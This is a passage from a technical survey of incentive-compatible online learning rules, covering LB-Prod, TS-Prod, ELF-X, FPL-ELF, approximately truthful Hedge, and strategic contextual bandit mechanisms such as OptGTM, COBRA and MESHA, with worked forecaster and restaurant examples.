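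Under LB-Prod, the chosen expert gives up a fraction ηℓ of its share, where ℓ is its loss. The site then divides this amount among all the experts, including the chosen one, in proportion to the squares of their shares. Suppose η is 0.5 and experts A, B and C have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The site picks B, who reports an 80% chance of rain. The day stays dry, so B's quadratic loss is 0.64, and B gives up 0.5 × 0.64 × 30%, or 9.6 percentage points.

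| Forecaster | Share before | Square of share | Gives up | Gets back | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 6.32 | 56.32% |
| B | 30% | 0.09 | 9.60 | 2.27 | 22.67% |
| C | 20% | 0.04 | 0 | 1.01 | 21.01% |

B's next share is 0.3 − 0.1145ℓ, which is linear in its loss, so the rule is truthful.

The site divides the amount given up in proportion to the squares of the experts' shares, which keeps the rule fair to large and small experts. It picks an expert with probability π, and that expert gives up an amount proportional to π, so on average the expert gives up an amount proportional to π². If all the experts had the same loss, each would get back on average what it gave up. If the site divided the amount in proportion to the shares themselves, the larger experts' shares would shrink even when those experts were no worse than the others.

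No expert can lose more than a fraction η of its share in a round, so the shares stay positive without forced exploration. An expert that the site rarely picks also rarely loses share, so its share falls much more slowly than under Hedge. If one of two experts has a loss of 1 every round and the other has none, the bad expert's share after t rounds is roughly 1/(ηt). With η = 0.0083, it is still about 1% after 10,000 rounds, so the site will still pick that expert often enough to detect an improvement.

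LB-Prod is a linear approximation to online mirror descent with the log barrier as its penalty. That method multiplies each estimated loss by the expert's share, which cancels the division by the selection probability, known as importance weighting. Zimmert and Marinov therefore describe LB-Prod as "arguably" free of importance weighting. The approximation error adds only order ηT to the regret, so LB-Prod needs no loss shift.

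They proved that its regret is at most

2 + (K ln T)/η + 2ηT/(1 − η),

which is of order √(KT ln T) with a suitable η. The bound for ten experts and a million rounds is about 33,400. This is higher than the bound for WSU-UX with shifted losses, because ln T replaces ln K, but the rule is simpler and has only one parameter to set.

### TS-Prod, and what honesty costs

The bounds so far hold for any sequence of losses. A good bandit rule can keep its regret to order ln T if the losses are independent draws and one expert is better than all the others, but a site may not know in advance whether these conditions hold.

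Zimmert and Marinov's third rule, TS-Prod, works well in both cases without needing to be set for either one. It is a linear version of Tsallis-INF, Zimmert and Seldin's earlier algorithm for honest experts, which is a form of follow the regularized leader whose penalty depends on the square roots of the shares. In TS-Prod, the fraction of its share that an expert loses for a bad report is roughly proportional to 1/√π. In WSU-UX the fraction is proportional to 1/π̃, and in LB-Prod it doesn't depend on the share. TS-Prod therefore reduces the shares of rarely heard experts less than WSU-UX does, but more than LB-Prod does. Its learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, so it can be set without knowing the running time in advance.

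TS-Prod also shifts the losses, which corrects the approximation as in the modified WSU-UX. As the learning rate falls, the shift makes the update behave like follow-the-regularized-leader instead of online mirror descent. It also keeps every share far enough from zero that the site needs no separate exploration. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the report, so the rule remains linear and truthful.

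On independent losses, the regret of TS-Prod over T rounds is of order Σ (ln T)/Δ, where the sum is over all experts except the best and Δ is the gap between an expert's average loss and the best expert's. Increasing T from 1 million to 100 million raises this by a third, while √T grows tenfold. In the worst case, the regret of TS-Prod is of order √(KT) once T is large compared with the number of experts, K.

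| Rule | Truthful for myopic experts | Worst-case order of regret | Logarithmic regret on independent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | No | √(KT ln K) | Not guaranteed |
| WSU-UX | Yes | T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3) | Not guaranteed |
| WSU-UX with shifted losses | Yes | √(KT ln K) | Not guaranteed |
| LB-Prod | Yes | √(KT ln T) | Not guaranteed |
| TS-Prod | Yes | √(KT) | Yes |

No bandit rule can have worst-case regret of lower order than √(KT), even if every expert is honest. For myopic experts, ensuring truthfulness therefore increases the site's worst-case regret by at most a constant factor. That factor may matter in a short run, and the bounds don't show how large it is in practice.

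The incentive to be honest is exact, but it is very weak because the learning rates are small. In the modified WSU-UX with ten experts and a million rounds, the learning rate η is about 0.0002. A forecaster with a 10% share who believes the chance of rain is 50% but reports 100% lowers its expected share for the next day by only about 0.004 percentage points. Any outside reason to misreport, such as viewers who dislike unexpected rain, could easily outweigh this.

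All these guarantees also assume that an expert cares only about the next round. The first version of Zimmert and Marinov's paper left open the case of experts who plan further ahead. In 2025, Komiyama and colleagues gave a truthful bandit rule for forward-looking experts, but its regret is again of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

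## 2021–2025: experts who plan many rounds ahead

Under Weighted-Score Update, an expert that cares only about its share in the next round has no reason to lie. But an expert that hopes to win a prize at the end of the season, or to be chosen as often as possible over a year, cares about its share in much later rounds. Freeman and colleagues showed that such an expert can gain from a false report in the current round, although the gain in their example is tiny.

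### A small lie that pays off a day later

Forecasters A and B start with equal shares. A believes the chance of rain is 70% on day 1 and 60% on day 2, while B reports 40% and then 0%. A wants the largest possible expected share after day 2. Each day, Weighted-Score Update changes A's share by

η·π(1 − π)·(B's loss − A's loss),

where π is A's share at the start of that day. A expects to gain on both days, because by its own beliefs no other report has a lower expected loss than its own. The size of the gain on day 2 depends on π(1 − π), which is highest when the shares are equal and falls off in both directions. A large change in A's share on day 1, whether up or down, therefore reduces what A can expect to gain on day 2. A can make that change smaller by moving its first report slightly towards B's.

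With η = 0.5, A expects a share of 55.60% after day 2 if it is honest. Its best report on day 1 is about 69.4%, which raises that share by about four millionths. At lower learning rates, the size of the best lie shrinks in proportion to η² and the gain in proportion to η⁵. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a report of 69.9%, which raises A's expected share only if η is above about 0.15. (Their paper gives a threshold of 0.07 because of an algebra slip.) They left open whether Weighted-Score Update can ever create a larger incentive to lie.

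### Why contests with one winner reward risky reports

The problem is much worse in a contest that gives a single prize to the forecaster with the best total score. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she cannot win because her quadratic loss is 0.25 whatever happens, while Bob's is only 0.01 if the event occurs and Charlie's is only 0.01 if it does not. If Alice reports 0% or 100% instead, her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

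A forecaster in such a contest needs the best score rather than a good average score, so predictions with a worse expected score can help if they make the score more variable. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest, for example, admitted to skewing his predictions.

### Event lotteries

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, proposed a contest that removes this motive. Their mechanism, ELF (Event Lotteries Forecaster Selection), holds a separate lottery for every event and gives one point to the winner. Among K forecasters, the chance that a forecaster wins the point is

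(1/K) × (1 − its own loss + the average loss of the others).

The formula for money payouts in weighted-score wagering, with equal stakes, instead sets each forecaster's chance of earning a point. The forecaster with the most points at the end wins the prize.

With only one event, Alice wins the point with probability 38.7% if she is honest and 30.3% if she reports 100%. With many events, a forecaster can consider each lottery separately, treating the points for all the other events as settled. Getting the point can only help the forecaster win the contest, while losing it to a rival can only hurt. A lower loss raises the forecaster's own chance of the point and lowers every rival's chance by the same amount. Honest reporting minimises the expected loss, so it is best in every lottery and therefore in the contest.

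The lotteries make the result very noisy. Suppose one of 100 forecasters is perfect, the other 99 are wrong about everything, and there are 100 events. The perfect forecaster wins each point with probability 2%, so it wins two points on average. The luckiest of the other 99 will usually have at least four. Frongillo and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that ELF needs at least of order K ln K events to find the best forecaster reliably. The same limit applies to every truthful contest that awards one point per event in an independent lottery and treats all forecasters alike, as long as a change in one forecaster's report never raises both its own chance of the point and a rival's, or lowers both.

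### ELF-X and its missing regret bound

ELF picks one winner at the end of a contest, but an online learner has to choose a forecaster every day. Freeman and colleagues turned ELF into a learning rule by rerunning the whole contest each day. The learner holds new lotteries for all past days and follows the forecaster who wins the most points.

Plain ELF can do badly when the site uses it this way. Suppose one forecaster always reports 100% and another always reports 0%. Whoever is right is certain to win that day's point, so there is no randomness left and the site follows the forecaster with the better record. If rainy and dry days alternate, the records are level every other day, and on the days in between the leader is always wrong. The site loses 0.75 a day on average, compared with 0.5 for either forecaster, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

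The modified rule, ELF-X, replaces the average loss of the other forecasters with the average loss of all forecasters. In the same example, the correct forecaster wins the point with probability 75% instead of 100%. The rule remains truthful, including for forecasters who care about any later day.

Freeman and colleagues could not prove that ELF-X has no regret. In their tests on FiveThirtyEight's football forecasts, its average regret seemed to fall over the season, most clearly with groups of five forecasters. But it did worse than Weighted-Score Update on the same forecasts, and much worse with larger groups. In their simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds, it was again slower to learn. It briefly did better than the other rules after the best group of experts changed halfway through, probably because it had moved less weight to the group that was best before. When the learners published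 weighted averages, ELF-X did best. This is weak evidence that the rule is good, because a simple average of all 50 beliefs was already hard to beat in this simulation, and a slow learner stays close to equal weights.

They concluded that Weighted-Score Update would be the better choice in practice even with forward-looking experts, because those experts gain little by lying. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a few examples rather than a general bound.

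### Keeping every sensible report close to the truth

Frongillo and colleagues instead accepted that experts might lie a little and looked for a rule that limits how much they would lie. Their experts can have almost any aims for the future. In each round, an expert assigns a value of zero or more to being chosen in each later round, and at least one of these values must be positive. An expert may care only about the last round, value all rounds equally, or change its priorities over time.

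They call a rule γ-approximately truthful if every report more than γ away from an expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report gives the expert a higher expected payoff whatever the other experts report. This is stricter than the common definition, which requires only that an expert can't gain much by lying. A site could meet the common definition by choosing forecasters at random on 99% of days. No lie could then raise a forecaster's chance of being chosen by more than one percentage point, but the best report might still be 0% or 100%.

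The main result is that follow the regularized leader is approximately truthful if the learning rate η is low and the penalty has a suitable shape. With an entropy penalty, the algorithm is Hedge with a constant learning rate, called multiplicative weights in the paper. If η is below one quarter, an expert in this version has no reason to misreport its belief by more than 4η.

To see why, take a forecaster who hopes to be chosen on some later day, and suppose the weather and the reports on all days except today are fixed. Its chance on the later day depends on total losses up to then. Its best report today satisfies

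odds of the best report = odds of the belief × (s_rain / s_dry),

where s_rain is the amount by which a slightly lower total loss would raise its chance if today is rainy, and s_dry is the same amount if today is dry. If the two are equal, honesty is best. Under Hedge, s equals ηπ(1 − π), where π is the forecaster's share on the later day. One day's weather changes each forecaster's total loss by at most 1, so it changes s by a factor of at most exp(3η). The best report is therefore within exp(3η) − 1 of the belief, which is less than 4η.

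This limit is the same whatever happens on the other days. A report beyond it is too far from the belief in every case, so it is also worse on average, for every later day the forecaster might care about. Because the loss is quadratic and the learning rate is low, the forecaster's expected chance has a single peak, so moving an extreme report back towards the belief always helps.

For ten forecasters and 10,000 days, the theorem's learning rate is about 0.0048, and the largest sensible lie is 1.9 percentage points. Actual lies would usually be smaller. For example, a forecaster with a tiny share who believes the chance of rain is 50% does best by reporting about 50.1% when everyone else reports 0%.

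The regret bound follows directly. A lie of 4η changes a quadratic loss by at most 8η. Adding this to the usual bound for reported losses, which Frongillo and colleagues take as 2ηT + (ln K)/η, gives a belief regret of at most

10ηT + (ln K)/η.

With η = √(ln K / (10T)), the regret bound is 2√(10T ln K), or about 960 over 10,000 days with ten forecasters. This is roughly three times the bound for honest experts under multiplicative weights and grows at the same rate. It was the first guarantee of vanishing regret for forward-looking experts, and it applies to a rule that many people were already using.

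A quadratic penalty does not work in place of entropy, because a forecaster's share can fall to exactly zero and stay there over a range of scores. Then s can be zero on a dry day and positive on a rainy one, which makes the ratio unbounded. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that the penalty has to resemble entropy. They also proved that follow the perturbed leader with Laplace noise is approximately truthful, and Sadeghi and Fazel later used this property for choosing several experts at once.

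### How many events a contest needs

A contest organiser can use the same rule to choose a winner, by calculating Hedge weights once, after the last event, and drawing the winner with those probabilities. Frongillo and colleagues measure a forecaster's error as the average squared distance between its beliefs and the true probabilities. A forecaster is ε-optimal if its error is at most ε above the lowest error among the contestants.

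With η = ε/40 and at least 200 ln(2K/δ)/ε² events, the contest selects an ε-optimal forecaster with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this rule, it never makes sense for a forecaster to report anything further than ε/10 from their belief. The table compares the guarantees for 100 forecasters, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

| Contest | Assumed behaviour | Events that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total loss wins | Honest | 1,400 |
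| ELF, original analysis | Honest reporting is best | 16 million |
| ELF, analysis by Frongillo and colleagues | Honest reporting is best | 1.4 million |
| Hedge | Reports within 1 percentage point of belief | 152,000 |

(The third figure uses the constant that the paper's proof supports, which is four times the one in its theorem.)

For a fixed δ, Hedge needs on the order of (ln K)/ε² events. No contest can improve on this order, even if the organiser knows what every forecaster believes. With two forecasters, the problem is like detecting a biased coin. If one always says yes, the other always says no, and every event has the same probability, either ½ + ε or ½ − ε, then it takes on the order of 1/ε² events to tell which forecaster is better.

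Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour does not worsen performance in this setting. That is true of the order of growth, but the constants are large. Kaggle's 2017 contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events, far fewer than the 180,000 or so that the theorem would require. The standard in the table is also lenient, because with ε = 0.1 a forecaster whose every probability is off by 30 percentage points counts as nearly as good as a perfect one.

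### FPL-ELF

In 2025, Komiyama and colleagues gave the first rule that is exactly truthful for forward-looking experts and has a proven regret bound. FPL-ELF, as the rule is called, uses lotteries that assign demerits instead of points.

1. For every past day, it draws one forecaster at random.
2. It gives that forecaster a demerit with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the forecaster's loss on that day.
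3. It follows the forecaster with the fewest demerits in total and breaks ties at random.

The next day, the site discards all the demerits and draws new ones. If the site draws a forecaster who was exactly right on the day in question, that forecaster still gets a demerit half the time. For a forecaster with a loss of 1, the chance is three quarters.

This example reuses the two forecasters who exposed the weakness in Weighted-Score Update. A believes the chance of rain is 70% on day 1 and 60% on day 2, B reports 40% and then 0%, and A wants the site to choose A on day 3. Given A's beliefs, A has a 28% chance of getting a demerit on day 2 and B has a 32.5% chance. The table shows how A's prospects depend on the day 1 lottery if A reports honestly.

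| Demerit for day 1 | Probability | A's chance of being chosen on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| B gets it | 28.75% | 86.00% |
| Nobody gets it | 43.63% | 52.25% |
| A gets it | 27.63% | 16.25% |

Altogether, A's chance is 52.01%. A's report for day 1 affects only the last two rows. If A's expected loss rises by some amount, an eighth of that amount moves from "nobody" to "A", and A's chance on day 3 drops from 52.25% to 16.25% in those cases. When A reports p on day 1, its overall chance is therefore

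0.5201 − 0.045(p − 0.7)²,

which is highest at p = 0.7, A's true belief. A report of 100% would lower A's chance to 51.60%.

Under Weighted-Score Update, A shaded its report to avoid a large change in its share, accepting a slightly worse average in return for a narrower spread. A cannot do this here, because the lottery turns its loss into a single yes-or-no event, and A can only make that event more or less likely.

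The general proof has the same structure. With any number of forecasters and any target day, a forecaster's chance of being chosen equals a constant minus a positive multiple of its expected loss today. The multiple is positive because there is some chance that nobody gets any other demerit, in which case a single demerit affects the choice. An honest report is therefore strictly better than any other. Since this holds for every target day, honesty is also best for a forecaster that cares about a combination of days.

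### Why only one forecaster can get a demerit

Komiyama and colleagues proved that the mechanism is not truthful if the site holds a separate lottery for each forecaster instead of drawing one forecaster at random per day. Separate lotteries would give much more accurate records, because they would use every report the site has seen.

Suppose forecaster A believes there is an even chance of rain on each of two days. A expects its rival to report 100% on day 1 and to be exactly right on day 2. If both can get a demerit on the same day, A does best by reporting about 49.5% on day 1. Because A expects to be at a disadvantage on day 2, it values taking the lead on day 1 slightly more than not falling behind. Avoiding a demerit gives A the lead only if the rival gets one, which is more likely on a dry day, so A cares slightly more about its loss on dry days. With one draw per day, A and its rival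 can never both get a demerit, so A doesn't have this incentive.

### Demerits as a form of noise

FPL-ELF is a version of follow the perturbed leader in which the demerit lotteries supply the noise. In each round, an expert with loss ℓ gets a demerit with probability (½ + ℓ/4)/K. Counting each demerit as 4K and subtracting 2 per round gives ℓ on average for that round. Scaled this way, an expert's demerits are a noisy but unbiased estimate of its total loss, and the expert with the fewest demerits is the perturbed leader.

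The noise in FPL-ELF builds up round by round, as in a random walk. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu analysed a simpler rule of this kind in 2013, with independent coin tosses as noise. In FPL-ELF, the noise depends on the losses and varies in size from round to round, so Komiyama and colleagues had to develop new probability bounds.

The regret analysis counts how often the leader changes. It uses a copy of the rule that keeps its old draws. In each round, this copy selects each expert with the same probability as the original rule, so its expected regret is the same. Demerits make the lead more stable than points would. With demerits, the leader can lose its place only if the learner draws it and gives it a demerit, and the learner draws it in only one round out of K on average. If the lotteries awarded points, any of the other K − 1 experts could catch up when the learner drew them.

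The proven regret is of order √(TK) ln T when T is at least K. The paper's abstract leaves out the logarithm, which Komiyama and colleagues believe comes from their method of proof rather than the rule. With honest experts, the best possible order is √(T ln K). The number of experts matters much more here because the learner's estimates of their losses are noisy. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the noise in one expert's estimated total loss has a standard deviation of roughly 900 to 1,050, so the learner can't reliably tell apart two experts whose totals differ by a few hundred.

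The bound also has large constants. One of its terms is 16√(TK ln K), which is about 7,700 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, where regret cannot exceed 10,000. Over a million rounds, this term is about 77,000, or 0.077 per round.

### Hearing one forecaster a day

In the bandit version, FPL-ELF-ε, the site learns only on a randomly chosen fraction ε of days, when it consults a forecaster picked uniformly at random and records the result. On all other days, it holds the demerit lotteries for the recorded days only and follows the forecaster with the fewest demerits.

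A report affects a forecaster's future only if it is made on one of the randomly chosen days. The site does not reveal in advance which days these are, so a forecaster always has some reason to be honest. Finding out which past days counted does not help the forecaster.

Exploring on a fraction ε of days adds at most εT to the regret, while the noise in the smaller set of records adds a term of order √(TK/ε). The two are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) ln T. With ten forecasters and a million days, the site explores on about 2% of days. As far as Komiyama and colleagues knew, no earlier bandit rule was even approximately truthful for forward-looking experts.

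The site can avoid most of this extra regret if it can consult one additional forecaster, chosen at random, each day. It then uses that forecaster's loss for its records and follows its preferred forecaster every day. This brings the regret back to order √(TK) ln T, and an agency that pays for each report only has to double its daily payment.

Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful rule can have regret of lower order than √(TK) with full information. They also believe that T^(2/3) is unavoidable with bandit feedback, although elsewhere in the paper they call this unclear. They prove neither claim. The failure of separate lotteries and the limit on one-point-per-event contests give the claims some support, but each concerns only one kind of design. For myopic experts, the T^(2/3) rate of the first truthful bandit rule turned out to be avoidable, though many people might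 have guessed otherwise.

### What forecasters must believe about the future

All these results assume limits on what experts believe about later rounds. In the model of Frongillo and colleagues, an expert's beliefs about the events are fixed at the start and independent of one another, and the expert does not revise them after seeing other reports. The rivals' reports are fixed too, so no expert can respond to others' earlier reports. Frongillo and colleagues expect their result to hold without this last restriction but did not prove it.

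Komiyama and colleagues use a weaker condition called belief independence, which Witkowski and colleagues introduced. It allows an expert's beliefs about its rivals' reports to be correlated with its beliefs about the outcomes within a round. A forecaster may believe, for example, that its rival usually reports a high chance of rain on days when it does rain. But what happens in one round must not change the expert's beliefs about any other round.

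Without this condition, even FPL-ELF rewards lies. Suppose A believes there is a 50% chance of rain today, while its rival reports 100% using a new computer model it is trying out. If it rains, A will conclude that the model works and expect the rival to be far better for the rest of the season. If it stays dry, A will expect the two to be about equally good. The site will almost certainly not choose A at the end of the season if it rains today, so A's loss today matters to it almost only if it stays dry. A therefore does best by reporting a chance of rain close to 0%.

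This is a serious restriction in practice. Forecasters who compete for months learn how good their rivals are, and the errors of a weather model or an opinion poll tend to persist. A site also could not easily check whether its forecasters meet the condition, because it concerns their beliefs rather than their reports.

### Exact or approximate truthfulness

| Rule | Feedback | Honesty of forward-looking experts | Order of belief regret |
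|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-Score Update | Full | Small lies can pay; no general limit known | No bound proven for such experts |
| ELF-X | Full | Exact | No bound proven |
| Hedge with a constant low rate | Full | Lies of at most 4η | √(T ln K) |
| FPL-ELF | Full | Exact | √(TK) ln T |
| FPL-ELF-ε | Bandit | Exact | T^(2/3)K^(1/3) ln T |

If a site's only goal is accuracy, Hedge with a low learning rate has the better guarantee. With ten forecasters and a million days, its belief regret is at most about 9,600, about an eighth of the 77,000 term in FPL-ELF's bound. Forecasters can still lie by up to 0.2 percentage points under Hedge, but its regret bound already includes the resulting harm.

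The main argument for exact truthfulness is that if a forecaster's best report depends on what rivals will say, the forecaster may spend effort predicting them instead of the weather. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their approach. An organiser can reduce it by lowering the learning rate η further, since forecasters then gain less from strategising, but a contest with a tenth of the learning rate needs ten times as many events. Frongillo and colleagues suggest studying how low η must be before forecasters stop bothering to strategise.

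The incentive to be honest is as weak here as under the truthful bandit rules for myopic experts. Suppose two equally good forecasters compete under FPL-ELF for 10,000 days, and one reports 100% on a single day when it believes 50%. Its chance of being chosen at the end falls by only about 0.017 percentage points.

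## 2022–2026: arms that misdescribe or duplicate themselves

A site that recommends restaurants might predict a reader's rating from facts such as ingredient freshness and service speed. The restaurants often supply these facts themselves, and they may lie to get more recommendations. Lying about these facts costs a restaurant nothing, whereas inflating its ratings requires spending money on things like free desserts.

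Researchers call this problem a contextual bandit because the learner sees information about each arm before it chooses. In the linear version, a feature vector of d numbers describes each arm. The arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same weights for every arm. The learner doesn't know the weights, written θ, and estimates them from past descriptions and rewards. LinUCB, the linear form of the upper confidence bound rule, pulls the arm with the highest sum of predicted reward and an exploration bonus, which is larger for descriptions unlike those it has already tried.

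### How a false description wins

*Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studies arms that try to maximize how often they are pulled and can report any feature vector of length up to 1. Rewards still depend on the true features.

Suppose θ is (0.8, 0.4) for freshness and speed. Restaurant A's true features are (0.6, 0.3), so its average rating is 0.60. Restaurant B's are (0.4, 0.2), so its average rating is 0.40. B describes itself as (0.8, 0.4), which is 4/3 times A's description. Under LinUCB, the prediction and the bonus both scale with the description, so B's index is 4/3 of A's whatever the site has learned.

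| Reports | Site recommends | Average rating | Predicted rating of A | Regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A every time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only B exaggerates | B every time | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2,000 |
| Both make the best-looking claim | Either at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

When only B exaggerates, the site never detects its mistake. It receives ratings of 0.40 for a restaurant described as (0.8, 0.4), so it underestimates how much freshness and speed matter and underrates A.

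The last row is the equilibrium, because an arm that the site passes over can always do better by reporting the vector with the highest index. Every arm therefore reports that vector, and the site chooses at random. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that LinUCB has linear regret in every Nash equilibrium, except in problems where choosing at random would do well. The same is true of a site that knows θ and picks the highest reported reward, and of an earlier rule built to withstand corrupted descriptions, whose guarantee is useful only if the total corruption is small.

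### A grim trigger

The site can catch B by comparing its ratings with its claims. Suppose first that the site knows θ, so that it can convert each description into a promised rating. It recommends the restaurant with the highest promise, and permanently excludes a restaurant after n recommendations if

total promised > total received + 2√(n ln T).

Game theorists call this kind of permanent punishment a grim trigger. The last term allows for bad luck. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring random fluctuations, B is excluded after 231 recommendations if it claims 0.80, and after about 920 if it claims only slightly more than A's 0.60.

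An arm that is sometimes the best choice can lie more, because its allowance grows with every recommendation it gets. Suppose A is better by 0.2 for half the readers and B is better by 0.2 for the other half. B can report honestly when it is better and claim to be slightly better than A when it is worse. Over 10,000 rounds, B can take about 2,650 of A's 5,000 recommendations (53%) without being excluded. Over a million rounds, it can take about 27,000 of 500,000 (5%).

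Honesty is therefore only an approximate equilibrium. If the others are honest, an arm can gain at most order √(T ln T) pulls by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues also bounded the regret in every Nash equilibrium, at order K²√(KT ln T) for K arms. Even without the constant factor, the bound is about 17,000 for five arms and 10,000 rounds, which is more than the site could lose. They believe the K² factor is an artefact of the proof.

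Exact honesty is possible if rewards have no noise. The site excludes an arm at the first mismatch, and in the last K + 1 rounds it picks at random among the remaining arms. A lie gains an arm at most one pull but loses it an expected (K + 1)/K pulls at the end, which is slightly more than one. When rewards are noisy, a single lie cannot be distinguished from the noise, and Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that no rule can then combine exact honesty with low regret.

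Their guarantees assume that no arm ever understates its value, but they give an example where an arm gains by doing so. One arm is worth 0 and 1 in alternate rounds and always claims to be worth ½, while its rival is always worth ¼. If every reward is 0 or 1, the site can't tell the first arm from one that is worth ½ in every round. The first arm gets every pull instead of the half it would get by reporting truthfully, and the site loses 1,250 in total reward over 10,000 rounds.

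### When the site has to learn θ

If θ is unknown, the arms' false descriptions also distort the site's estimate of it. Kleine Buening and colleagues' second rule, the Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM), avoids this problem by fitting separate coefficients to each arm's own descriptions and rewards. These coefficients may be wrong, but the site only needs them to predict rewards accurately. If B always claims (0.8, 0.4), the site learns that this description earns 0.40 when it comes from B, so B gains nothing by lying.

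B could instead describe itself honestly until the site trusts its estimate and then start to exaggerate. The trigger limits this by adding up cautious versions of the predictions the site made at each pull and excluding the arm if the total is too far above the rewards the site received. The site has to use its original predictions. Predictions recalculated with its latest estimate would roughly match the rewards, because the site fitted that estimate to them.

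Because the site can't pool what it learns across arms, OptGTM's regret with honest arms is √K times the best possible, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Kleine Buening and colleagues compared OptGTM with LinUCB on simulated arms that learned to misdescribe themselves. Five arms played 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds, and after every epoch each arm adjusted its description in the direction that seemed likely to bring it more pulls. LinUCB did better than OptGTM while the arms were honest, but by the last epoch it was almost as bad as choosing at random. OptGTM's regret hardly changed, and although the arms still misdescribed themselves, they gained little from it. The experiment is useful evidence because it lets the arms respond to each algorithm without assuming that they have reached an equilibrium.

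### What permanent exclusion can cost

When θ is known, the chance that the trigger excludes any honest arm is at most 1/T², or one in 100 million over 10,000 rounds. But this assumes the linear model is exactly right. An honest restaurant might have ratings 0.1 below the prediction for reasons the features don't capture, and the site would exclude it after about 3,700 recommendations. OptGTM is less prone to this error because it fits each arm separately.

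The regret bounds also assume equilibrium play, in which arms understand the threat and avoid exclusion for as long as it matters. If B in the half-and-half example lies carelessly and the site excludes it after 500 rounds, the site loses about 950 over the remaining 9,500 rounds. If A is excluded too, the rule requires the site to recommend nobody, so it earns nothing. The site must therefore commit to a punishment that also hurts itself. It also isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists, because a tiny change in a report can change which arm the site picks. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest making the choice slightly random to guarantee one.

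### COBRA

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *COBRA*, argue for checking an arm's claims against the other arms' data because its own record is a poor standard. To test B, COBRA estimates θ from every other arm's data, calculates a cautious estimate of the total reward B's descriptions should have earned, and excludes B if its actual rewards fall too far short. With many ratings for A, the site can estimate that (0.8, 0.4) should earn about 0.80, so B's average of 0.40 reveals its misreport. The idea comes from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a family of auctions in which a bidder's payment depends on the other bids.

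Like LinUCB, COBRA pools all the data to choose an arm, which lowers regret when the arms are honest. The table omits constants and, for the last two rules, logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Basis of the check | Regret with honest arms | Regret in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, θ known | The known θ | 1/T | K²√(KT ln T) |
| OptGTM | The arm's own record | d√(KT) | dK²√(KT) |
| COBRA | The other arms' records | d√T | d√T + √(KT), under extra assumptions |

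Verma and colleagues define a rule as incentive-compatible if honesty is a Nash equilibrium, but their theorem claims only an approximate equilibrium, in which an arm can gain at most about d√T pulls by lying. Even this claim doesn't hold in general. In the two-restaurant example, B wins every round from the start, so the site never collects ratings for A, and the check has no data to judge B by. B is therefore never excluded and gets all 10,000 recommendations by lying, when it would get none by being honest. The error in the proof is that it limits a liar's gains with a bound derived for honest reports.

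The bound for every equilibrium doesn't cover the example either. It assumes that the site's optimistic prediction for a description is never below what that description would actually earn, but in the example the prediction settles near 0.40 for a description worth 0.80. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that if several arms exaggerate, all the estimates become biased, and that they can't guarantee anything without assumptions of this kind. They also assume that the arms don't collude.

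In simulations with five arms and ten features, COBRA had lower regret than LinUCB and OptGTM. But the simulated arms exaggerated by random amounts, typically 10% to 20%, and did not look for the most profitable lie. COBRA also did better when every arm was honest. In that case, the basic version of COBRA makes the same choices as LinUCB unless it excludes an arm, so its advantage can't come from better incentives.

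### Choosing one applicant from many

Some learning algorithms are designed to find the best arm within a fixed number of trials, regardless of the rewards earned along the way. *MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a hiring platform with K applicants and T interviews. Each applicant submits a profile and wants to be the one hired.

When profiles are honest, the best methods use them to decide whom to interview. One standard approach, G-optimal design, allocates interviews to minimize the largest uncertainty about any applicant's score. If an applicant's profile is a mixture of other profiles, interviews with the others are enough to predict that applicant's score, so this approach may never interview that applicant, and dishonest applicants can exploit this.

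Suppose the job needs coding and writing, each with a coefficient of 0.6.

| Applicant | True profile | True score | Claimed profile | Share of interviews | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.54 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0 | 0.405 |
| B | (0.75, 0) | 0.45 | (1, 0) | One half | 0.45 |
| C | (0, 0.75) | 0.45 | (0, 1) | One half | 0.45 |

The platform interviews only B and C, and estimates a coefficient of 0.45 for each skill. It rejects A, the best applicant, without an interview. A grim trigger doesn't help, because B's and C's interviews match the predictions. Li and Zhong call this a starvation attack, and prove that it can work whenever the best applicant's profile is a weighted sum of the others' profiles, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1.

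This is not an equilibrium, because A could also misreport. If A claimed (0.7, 0.7), the platform would predict a score of 0.63 and hire A, still without an interview. In Li and Zhong's own example, the best arm also doesn't use a more flattering description that would have won. The attack therefore shows what can happen to an honest applicant, but not who would be hired if every applicant misreported strategically.

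Their algorithm, MESHA, interviews all remaining applicants equally often, so no profile can affect how often anyone is interviewed. It works in rounds of elimination. With eight applicants and 2,400 interviews, for example:

1. The platform interviews each applicant 100 times and fits separate coefficients to each one's profile and scores.
2. It excludes any applicant whose profile predicts much better scores than the interviews produced.
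3. It keeps the better half by estimated score, and then repeats the process with 200 interviews each for four applicants and 400 each for two.

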